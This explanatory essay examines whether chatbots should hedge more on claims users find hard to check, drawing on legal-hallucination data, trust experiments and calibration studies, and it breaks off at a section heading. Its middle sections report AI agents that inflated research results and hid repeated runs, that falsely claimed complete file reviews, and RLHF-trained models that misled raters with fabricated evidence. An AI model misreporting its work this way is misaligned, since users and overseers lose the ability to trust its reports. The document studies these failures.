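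Fabricated citations still reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Judges have missed fabrications too. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case in which, according to the database, both a prosecutor and a judge had used AI.

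On a cost-benefit account, lawyers have little excuse for not checking their citations. In May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 in a case involving one fabricated citation. If looking up a case takes two minutes and the lawyer charges $300 an hour, the check costs $10. Even ignoring the harm to the client and the lawyer's reputation, that is worth spending if the lawyer thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the case doesn't exist. A lawyer who skips the check must think the risk is below 1%, expect nobody to notice, or not be weighing the risk at all.

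The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, so the fall is not good evidence that lawyers check more. The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin will probably find more cases from recent months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, so Charlotin has evidently added many older cases since then.

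The database can't show what share of fabricated citations lawyers catch, because nobody knows how many they found and removed before filing. Charlotin himself does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. A court can establish that a case does not exist by looking it up, but somebody has to read a real case carefully to discover that it does not support the argument. Some weak arguments are apparent only to a lawyer who knows the client. The cases therefore show that people skip quick checks even when a mistake could have serious consequences, but not that more errors get through in easy-to-check claims than in hard-to-check ones.

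### Checking cost or catch rate

In the threshold formula, caution depends on the catch rate, and the effort needed to check a claim can be a misleading substitute for that rate. Suppose one user in ten makes a ten-second check on one claim, half of users make an hour-long check on another, and every check exposes any error. The catch rate is 10% for the first claim and 50% for the second. A chatbot that hedged more on claims that take more effort to check would be more cautious about the second claim, even though the first has the lower catch rate and so needs more caution.

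Knowing how hard a claim is to check still helps identify when the catch rate will be low. If users have no practical way to check a claim, the rate must be low unless they already know the answer. If checking is easy, the rate could be high or low, as the unopened links and fabricated citations illustrate. A developer who can estimate only the difficulty of checking could therefore use it to raise the assertion threshold for hard-to-check claims, but should not use it to lower the threshold for easy ones.

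Hedges may even be most useful on claims that are easy to check, if users trust those claims too much. Suppose a chatbot is 95% confident that a legal case exists but states it flatly, and a lawyer puts the chance of error at 0.5%. If looking the case up is worthwhile only when that chance is above 1%, the lawyer won't bother. If the chatbot instead reports its actual confidence, without understating it, and the lawyer believes it, the lawyer's estimate rises to 5% and the check becomes worth making.

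## What hedges and sources do to people's trust

A hedge can prompt a user to check a claim, but it also changes how much they trust claims they never check. Lower trust helps only if people mainly lose trust in wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 90 of them right, and the person accepts 90% of the answers whether they are right or wrong. The table uses made-up counts to show two ways hedges might then lower trust. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

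| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81 | 9 | 82 |
| Hedges lower trust in all answers | 54 | 6 | 58 |
| Hedges lower trust in wrong answers only | 81 | 6 | 85 |

Either way, hedges keep the person from accepting three wrong answers, but if they lower trust generally, the person also rejects 27 right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

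If half of the answers were wrong, a general fall in trust would do no harm by this measure, since the person would make 50 good decisions either way. Many experiments make the AI wrong half of the time to collect enough errors to study, so their overall results can make hedging look better than it would be with a chatbot that is usually right.

### Hedges and decisions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. Half the answers began with a hedge in two of the groups. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and another saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could also search the web.

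People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges undid most but not all of the harm from an unreliable system.

The next table shows how often people in the two hedging groups gave the right final answer.

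| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. By these figures, the hedge makes people more accurate overall only if the answer has at least a 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26% chance of being wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. When a calibrated AI is 95% confident, a first-person hedge is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one.

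These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, and they may understate the benefit of hedging. People in the first-person group were right on 43.6% of the questions where the AI was wrong but didn't hedge, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedged answers may have made the first-person group warier of all the answers.

The experiment also gives a rough value for *d* in the threshold formula, the share of uncaught losses that a hedge prevents. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67% of the wrong answers, while people who saw a first-person hedge on a wrong answer accepted 48%, a reduction of about 28%. Compared with the unhedged wrong answers that the same group saw, the reduction was only about 15%. The calculation for the tenant's court claim assumed 50%. Using 28% instead lowers the assertion threshold from about 0.96 to 0.92,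 and using 15% lowers it to 0.85. Either way, a chatbot that is 95% confident should state the claim without a hedge. The tenant may also benefit less from a hedge than the participants did, since the participants could look for the answer online.

Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in the hedging groups why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. More than half (102) said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only five said the hedge was meant to encourage them to check. Some suspected the system was avoiding responsibility. So if a chatbot hedged only because a claim was hard to check, most readers would probably think it had struggled to find the answer. Critics of extra hedging worry about this mixed signal.

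Hedges that match a model's confidence can bring users' trust closer to the model's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), found that users' confidence in three models' answers was a poorer guide to accuracy than the models' own confidence. The researchers then selected the version of each answer whose wording suited the model's confidence. This narrowed the gap between users and models in calibration and in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But they made the selection after people had given their ratings, so nobody used a system that hedged this way throughout. The study also measured people's confidence, which may not predict their actions.

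A model needs discrimination for its hedges to lower trust only in wrong answers. The small models described earlier often lacked it, so their calibrated wording did little to help raters.

### Confidence labels and first impressions

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all conducted in the United States in 2025. The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, agreed that knowing a chatbot's confidence would help, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

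The interviewees also wanted sources, though they did not always want to read them. One said they would probably not check them when in a rush, "because then I would have to do extra work". Another had followed links to websites that did not exist. Several preferred an excerpt from the source, which would take less effort to check than a whole page.

In the survey of 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common ways of verifying an answer. People more often looked online or reviewed the AI's sources. On average, they were close to neutral on whether fact-checking took too much time (2.92 out of 5). Only 39 people said they never verified answers, but records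 of how rarely people click on sources cast doubt on such self-reports.

For the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong starting dose of the drug, for example, was five times the right one. The answer came with one of the following:

- a label saying high or low confidence, either in plain text or in a more prominent bubble
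- a percentage, which was 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence
- no indicator at all

People rated the chatbot before and after learning whether its answer was right. The table gives differences in trust in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Before people learned the truth | Afterwards |
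|---|---|---|
| Source icons and percentages | 0.16 higher with source icons | No significant effect of indicators |
| Plain confidence label and percentages | 0.13 higher with the label | No significant effect of indicators |
| Right and wrong answers | 0.08 higher for right answers | 1.94 higher for right answers |
| Medical and gardening answers | 0.25 lower for medical answers | Still lower for medical answers |

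Indicators had small effects on first impressions, and people who saw one often gave ratings no different from those of people who saw none. People trusted percentages least, even though most interviewees had preferred them to labels.

The confidence level had a slightly more consistent effect. On average, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so low confidence lowered ratings about as much as an error did. It lowered trust in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as in the invented example. However, the researchers had assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right. If the chatbot had been less confident when it was wrong, its low confidence would have lowered trust mainly in wrong answers.

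The indicators understandably stopped mattering once people knew the truth, since people don't need a confidence label to judge an answer they know is wrong. But users may never learn the truth about a hard-to-check claim, such as the tenant's claim about the court, so small effects on first impressions could last much longer for these claims than they did in the experiment.

Participants were more sceptical of medical answers, whatever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators also had weaker effects on medical answers, but they found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic in the accuracy ratings. The scepticism supports the worry that extra hedging would count the same difficulty twice, because people may already discount medical claims. But the discount was modest and did not help people pick out the wrong dose. Participants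 also had no decision to make and could not open any sources, so they may have paid less attention than someone about to take the drug.

### Citations and explanations

Citations can raise trust even when they are worthless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI search answers on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust, and links that were broken, invalid or made up raised it as much as valid ones.

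In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers gave some answers citations picked at random from other people's questions. Even these raised trust, though less than relevant citations did, and five citations raised it no more than one. People hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 9.77% of the answers with citations. When they checked random citations this way, they trusted the answer about as much as one without citations (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10). Checking seems to have removed the undeserved trust, although people who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

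Trust ratings alone don't show whether people make worse decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions by giving 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, which were right half the time. The last column below estimates how often people would be right if the AI were right 90% of the time and they treated its answers the same way.

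| Shown with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Average in the experiment | Estimate for a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is better than a hedge that merely lowers trust. Sources alone gave the best average result, but an AI that is right 90% of the time would probably do better with both sources and explanations, because few of its answers would mislead people.

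The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike those many chatbots give, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not click. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even on questions where the AI was wrong and most people answered incorrectly.

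Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil appeared alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Most people accepted the wrong answer even when there was a contradiction. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

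An older experiment had found the same danger in explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people judge claims that their writers had designed to be hard to verify. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% after reading Wikipedia passages and 74% after reading an explanation from ChatGPT, which took less than half as long as the passages. The similar averages hid a large difference:

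| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |

By these figures, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Someone who cares most about avoiding false claims would still do better with the passages. Si and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both sides, which reduced overreliance but did not beat the passages overall. With only 16 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

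### Too many hedges

Frequent hedging can make people less willing to use an AI system. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the system (3.36), but they did less to improve people's accuracy than first-person hedges did.

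Even signs of high confidence can lower trust if they draw attention to uncertainty. Li and Aral tested highlighting uncertain text in orange and, for some answers, confident text in green. Trust fell with or without the green. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results, while people who saw reference links did more of both. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people shown first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The difference may be due to the task. Kim and colleagues asked people to find the right answer, while Li and Aral asked them how much they trusted the one they saw.

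Some people may ignore signs of uncertainty because they have already decided whether to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of AI answers to medical questions, many participants often checked answers even when they saw no information about uncertainty, and some others simply trusted the AI. Several who saw uncertainty information complained that they could not tell how the system had worked it out.

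Confident errors put people off too. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would be "very mad" about a high-confidence answer that proved wrong and would probably stop using AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), which followed people over a series of questions, confident wrong answers hurt their later performance more than unconfident right ones did. This is some reason for caution, and Warren and colleagues conclude that conservative confidence indicators may be preferable. But it also matters how often each kind of mistake happens. If a chatbot hedges claims that it is 95% confident about, it needlessly hedges 19 right answers for every confident error it avoids. That is worthwhile only if a confident error does more than 19 times as much harm as an unneeded hedge.

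None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they stop noticing hedges after weeks of use, and none let people choose between a cautious chatbot and a more confident one. A lower willingness to use a system suggests that some people would switch, but the experiments don't show how many.

None of them varied both hedging and how hard the answers were to check, either. The closest is *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park. It gave six people trivia answers with or without "I'm not sure" and with a citation that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. The hedge lowered acceptance of the answers from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated, and from 63% to 57% when it supported the answer.

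These results come from six participants, so they are only suggestive. Opening the source also took one click in every condition, so the results don't show what effect a hedge would have when checking is harder, such as when the user has to pay a lawyer to find out more.

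## Whether models' confidence is less reliable on hard-to-check claims

The threshold formula assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose that when the tenant's chatbot is 95% confident, it is right 95% of the time about dates in leases but only 80% of the time about what courts will do. Even someone who wants hedges to report only confidence should then want more caution about the court, because the chatbot is overconfident there. With the earlier numbers, the hedge would save the tenant £7 on average instead of 25p. It would also avoid the mixed signal, since "probably" would reflect the actual chance that the claim is true.

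Models' confidence could plausibly be less reliable on hard-to-check claims. Developers can correct a model's errors only if someone can check its answers, so errors that nobody can check remain after training. When developers instead ask people to rate answers, the raters may reward whatever persuades them, including unjustified confidence. Some evidence supports each part of this argument, but there is much less evidence for the conclusion.

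### Answers a program can mark

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where a program can determine whether an attempt succeeded: maths, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions with answers in a database. The list does not include predicting how a judge would read an unusual clause.

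However, grading a model's answer doesn't necessarily correct its confidence in that answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model states it confidently or cautiously. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this kind of training can therefore make calibration worse while accuracy improves.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to forecast news events and give a probability for each answer. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model's probabilities were so poor that it would have scored better by always stating 0%. Developers can reward calibration too, but only where they can check the answers. Models can therefore still be overconfident on checkable claims if developers don't train them to be calibrated.

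### Raters who reward what persuades them

When a program can't grade the answers, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that get high scores from a reward model that predicts people's ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers so that they could check people's judgments. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge it while able to consult the story. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The 35 judges for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the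 ten for the programming task were students with Python experience.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

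People approved more answers after training, although accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The reading model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed the few simple tests people ran. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

These were small models, and later work has cast doubt on how well the results represent ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which lacked the information needed for about 86% to 88% of the questions, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive instead of correct.

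Chandna and colleagues then repeated the second reading set-up with the full story, a newer model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human judging or the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues told them the limits were deliberate, because real raters also often have too little information.

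In a further run, which may be the most relevant to hard-to-check claims, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but cut the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. A reward model without the story is in much the same position as a rater who cannot check a claim, so the run suggests that such a rater may not teach a model to be right but won't necessarily teach it to mislead. This is uncertain because the model in training could not see the whole story either.

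The effect is clearer when persuasion is the explicit goal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for changing someone's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Ordinary raters don't set out to reward persuasion, though, and the result doesn't show how often they do so by accident.

These experiments measured what people believed, and none measured whether a model's own confidence rose more on claims that raters could not check. Concluding that the model's confidence was inflated requires a further inference that a model which learns to sound right also learns to report, or hold, too high a probability of being right.

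### Comparing calibration across domains

Researchers can't directly compare a model's calibration on checkable and uncheckable claims, because measuring calibration requires knowing which claims are true.

Calibration researchers acknowledge that their results on easily checked answers may not carry over to open-ended ones. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained models to estimate their confidence using maths and code that a program could mark, and lists as a limitation that this does not fully capture dialogue, summaries and open-ended questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, and describes calibration on open-ended clinical answers as a fundamentally harder problem. Even on multiple-choice questions, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance in the set that needed several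 steps of clinical reasoning.

How well models' confidence matches their accuracy varies widely, even among sets of questions that have answer keys. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and on spotting hallucinations, but underconfident on science questions and a school English test. The pattern mostly followed difficulty, with models overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

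Comparing law with arithmetic could be misleading. If a chatbot were more overconfident about court rulings than about sums, the reason might be that rulings are harder to predict rather than harder to check. The reason wouldn't matter to a tenant asking about a ruling, because the chatbot should lower its confidence either way. But a developer who wanted a general rule would need to know whether to base it on how hard the question is or on how hard the answer is to check.

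Overconfidence is also common where checking is easy. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, which software tests could mark, and estimate their chances of success. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more, while for successful attempts only 11% put it below 30%. So a lack of marking can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence. If a model is badly calibrated on all kinds of claims, its confidence needs correcting on easily checked ones too.

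### Whether calibration carries over

The argument from training would be much weaker if models could learn calibration on questions that developers can grade and apply it to questions they can't. The most encouraging result is from Chandak and colleagues, who had one AI model write about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They then trained another model to answer each question and give the probability that its answer was right. This time the reward covered both accuracy and calibration. The training also improved calibration on one set of short factual questions and two sets of exam-style questions, none of which involved forecasting.

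A user who receives a forecast cannot check it yet, but a trainer can check a model's forecasts by choosing events that happened after the model's knowledge ends. A developer could test predictions of court rulings the same way, at least for the kinds of dispute that reach court. Chandak and colleagues left out longer forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them, so the method does not extend easily to a page of legal advice.

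Other studies also found that some improvements in calibration carried over between neighbouring domains. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a method for improving calibration kept its advantage over rival methods when carried from maths to code and from code to maths. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusted the wording of answers to match the model's confidence. Adjustments fitted to one of three question sets also helped, on average, with the other two.

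Other studies had less success transferring calibration methods between types of problem. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted to easier maths problems helped on harder ones, but corrections fitted to harder problems generally made calibration worse on easier ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent improvement from transferring confidence signals between factual recall, logic and maths.

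All of these tests used questions with known answers, because researchers could not have scored them otherwise. They show that calibration sometimes carries over from one domain with checkable answers to another. Assuming that it also carries over to claims nobody can check is an extrapolation, and skills do not always transfer that way. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models with nearly identical accuracy on tasks with checkable answers scored from 29.9 to 61.2 on a test of open-ended answers, depending on how they had been trained.

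### Reports by research agents

Reports from AI agents on long projects show more directly what models say when their claims are hard to check. A user may have to read thousands of lines of an agent's records or rerun its experiments to confirm one of these reports.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, while Fable 5's gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and reported the inflated results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also made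 their methods sound more original than they were.

While working, Fable 5 had described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It had information that undermined its result but left most of it out of the write-up, so the problem was more than overconfidence.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, in 1,140 runs, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so:

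- Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.
- In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In another 27.5%, they didn't mention the gap.

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

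They suggest that training rewards models for appearing to finish a job, but they did not test this. The best support they cite is from OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

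Other research projects have produced similar findings. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 runs, in which about half of the reasoning records analysed contained untested claims. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its program averaged a score of about 17, against 3,395 for the standard method. The agent had not run a simple comparison that could have revealed the gap.

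Some agents avoid overstating their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two projects in which agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The lead agents also caught all five cases in which their helpers misreported something. They had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, which may explain why they were more careful than agents that overstate. Two projects are too few to show how common this behaviour is.

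These studies show that agents' reports are often unreliable, but they do not compare easy-to-check reports with hard-to-check ones. Ryan Greenblatt makes that comparison from personal experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check, and suspects that poor grading of such tasks in training is the cause. The argument predicts this pattern, but these observations also do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of being hard to check, and Greenblatt says that the tasks were unusual.

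Greenblatt also found that when asked whether they had completed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not. More hedging would be the wrong remedy for that, because "I have probably read every file" is still misleading if the agent's own records show that it skipped twelve. The agent should say which files it skipped, which is more accurate and easier to check.

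### When users and trainers can check different things

The main objection to the argument from training is that it concerns what the developer can check, while the proposed policy concerns what the user can check. Each can check some claims that the other cannot. A user may be unable to look up a figure in an expensive database, but a developer with a subscription can grade thousands of such answers. A user knows immediately whether a headache gets worse when they lie down, but the developer has no record of it.

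| Claim | User | Trainer | Does the argument support more caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve months at £850 is £10,200." | Easy to check | Easy to mark | No |
| "The landlord's company made a loss in 2019," according to a paywalled database | Hard to check | Easy to mark | No, if training also rewarded calibration |
| "Your headaches get worse when you lie down." | Easy to check | Hard to mark | Yes |
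| "A court would not enforce this unusual clause." | Hard to check | Hard to mark | Yes |

The argument therefore supports hedging more on claims that users find hard to check only to the extent that trainers also find those claims hard to grade. The two sets of claims probably overlap a good deal, since a lack of evidence or expertise hinders both users and trainers, but nobody seems to have measured the overlap.

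Trainers may be able to mark some claims that users find hard to check, so users' difficulty could be a poor guide to the model's reliability. Suppose that claims made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time if trainers could mark claims like them as right or wrong, and 80% of the time if not. Suppose also that trainers cannot mark 70% of the claims that are hard for users to check and 20% of the easy ones. The hard claims would then be right 84.5% of the time and the easy ones 92%. A chatbot that lowered its confidence to 84.5% for every hard claim would be better calibrated on average, but it would be too cautious about the 30% that trainers could mark and still too confident about the other 70%.

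A developer can improve on a policy based on how hard a claim is for the user to check, because the developer, unlike the user, knows which subjects had answers that could be graded in training. It could directly lower the model's confidence on the other subjects, including the headache claim, which that policy would leave unchanged. Deciding how far to lower it is harder, because measuring the model's error would require the answers that were missing from training. For some subjects, the developer could pay experts to grade a sample of the model's answers, which would be too expensive for a user with a single question.

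## How the behaviour could be trained

To hedge more on claims whose errors users are unlikely to catch, a model needs an estimate of its confidence, an estimate of how hard the particular user would find the claim to check, and a policy that turns both into wording. Researchers have several methods for estimating confidence and expressing it in words, but they have done much less work on estimating how hard a claim is for someone else to check.

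### Estimating the user's checking cost

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether seven models could identify when a check was worth its cost. In 74 of the scenarios, a model works with two unreliable partners. It can pay to test one of them before the work starts, and one partner may later be replaced. The rules specify every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. Testing was worth its cost in 42 of the 74 scenarios.

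Six of the seven models kept buying needless tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because their results could not have improved any later decision. In one scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake, skipping 8 of the 42 worthwhile tests. Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the full benchmark's 324 scenarios, so at least one current model can make these decisions well.

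The prompt stated these costs, and they were the model's own. A chatbot has to guess from a few messages how hard a check would be for somebody else, which the study did not test. But the study suggests that a good estimate would not be enough, since most of the models weighed costs against benefits badly even when given the numbers. Telling a model to "hedge when checking is hard" and leaving the rest to its judgement is therefore risky.

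A developer could train the estimate separately, for example by planting errors in a sample of answers, recording which ones people catch, and training a model to predict the catch rate from the claim, any sources given with it, and what the user has said about themselves. People with different knowledge, such as a tenant and a housing lawyer, would need to check the same claim. Some participants would also need not to be told to look for errors, because people who know they are checking will probably catch more than ordinary users do.

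### The confidence-target score

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and scoring answers as follows:

- a right answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
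- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t)

A model with confidence p expects to score p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) by answering, which is above zero only when p > t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, evidently a slip.)

They think the penalty might ideally reflect the real-world harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them. The effort of checking a claim also depends on the user, so building it into the score is difficult for the same reason.

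Still, the extension is simple to state, though it is an untested proposal. It would replace "I don't know" with a hedged claim and raise t as claims become harder to check, using the assertion thresholds derived earlier for the tenant's two claims.

| Claim | t | Flat and right | Flat and wrong | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lease ends on 31 August | 0.60 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A court would not enforce the ban | about 0.956 | 1 | about −21.5 | 0 |

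At 95% confidence, a flat claim about the date has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 1.5 ≈ 0.88, so the chatbot should state it flatly. A flat claim about the court has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 21.5 ≈ −0.13, so the chatbot should hedge. If the developer also set a minimum threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong date would rise from 1.5 to 9.

In this version, a hedged claim earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model that hedges gains nothing by getting the claim right. The developer could avoid this by scoring the model directly on the tenant's losses. For the court claim, the tenant loses £0 if it is flat and right, £90 if flat and wrong, £2 if hedged and right, and £47 if hedged and wrong. The threshold is still about 0.956, but the model now scores better for being right when it hedges.

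### Getting one model to follow different thresholds

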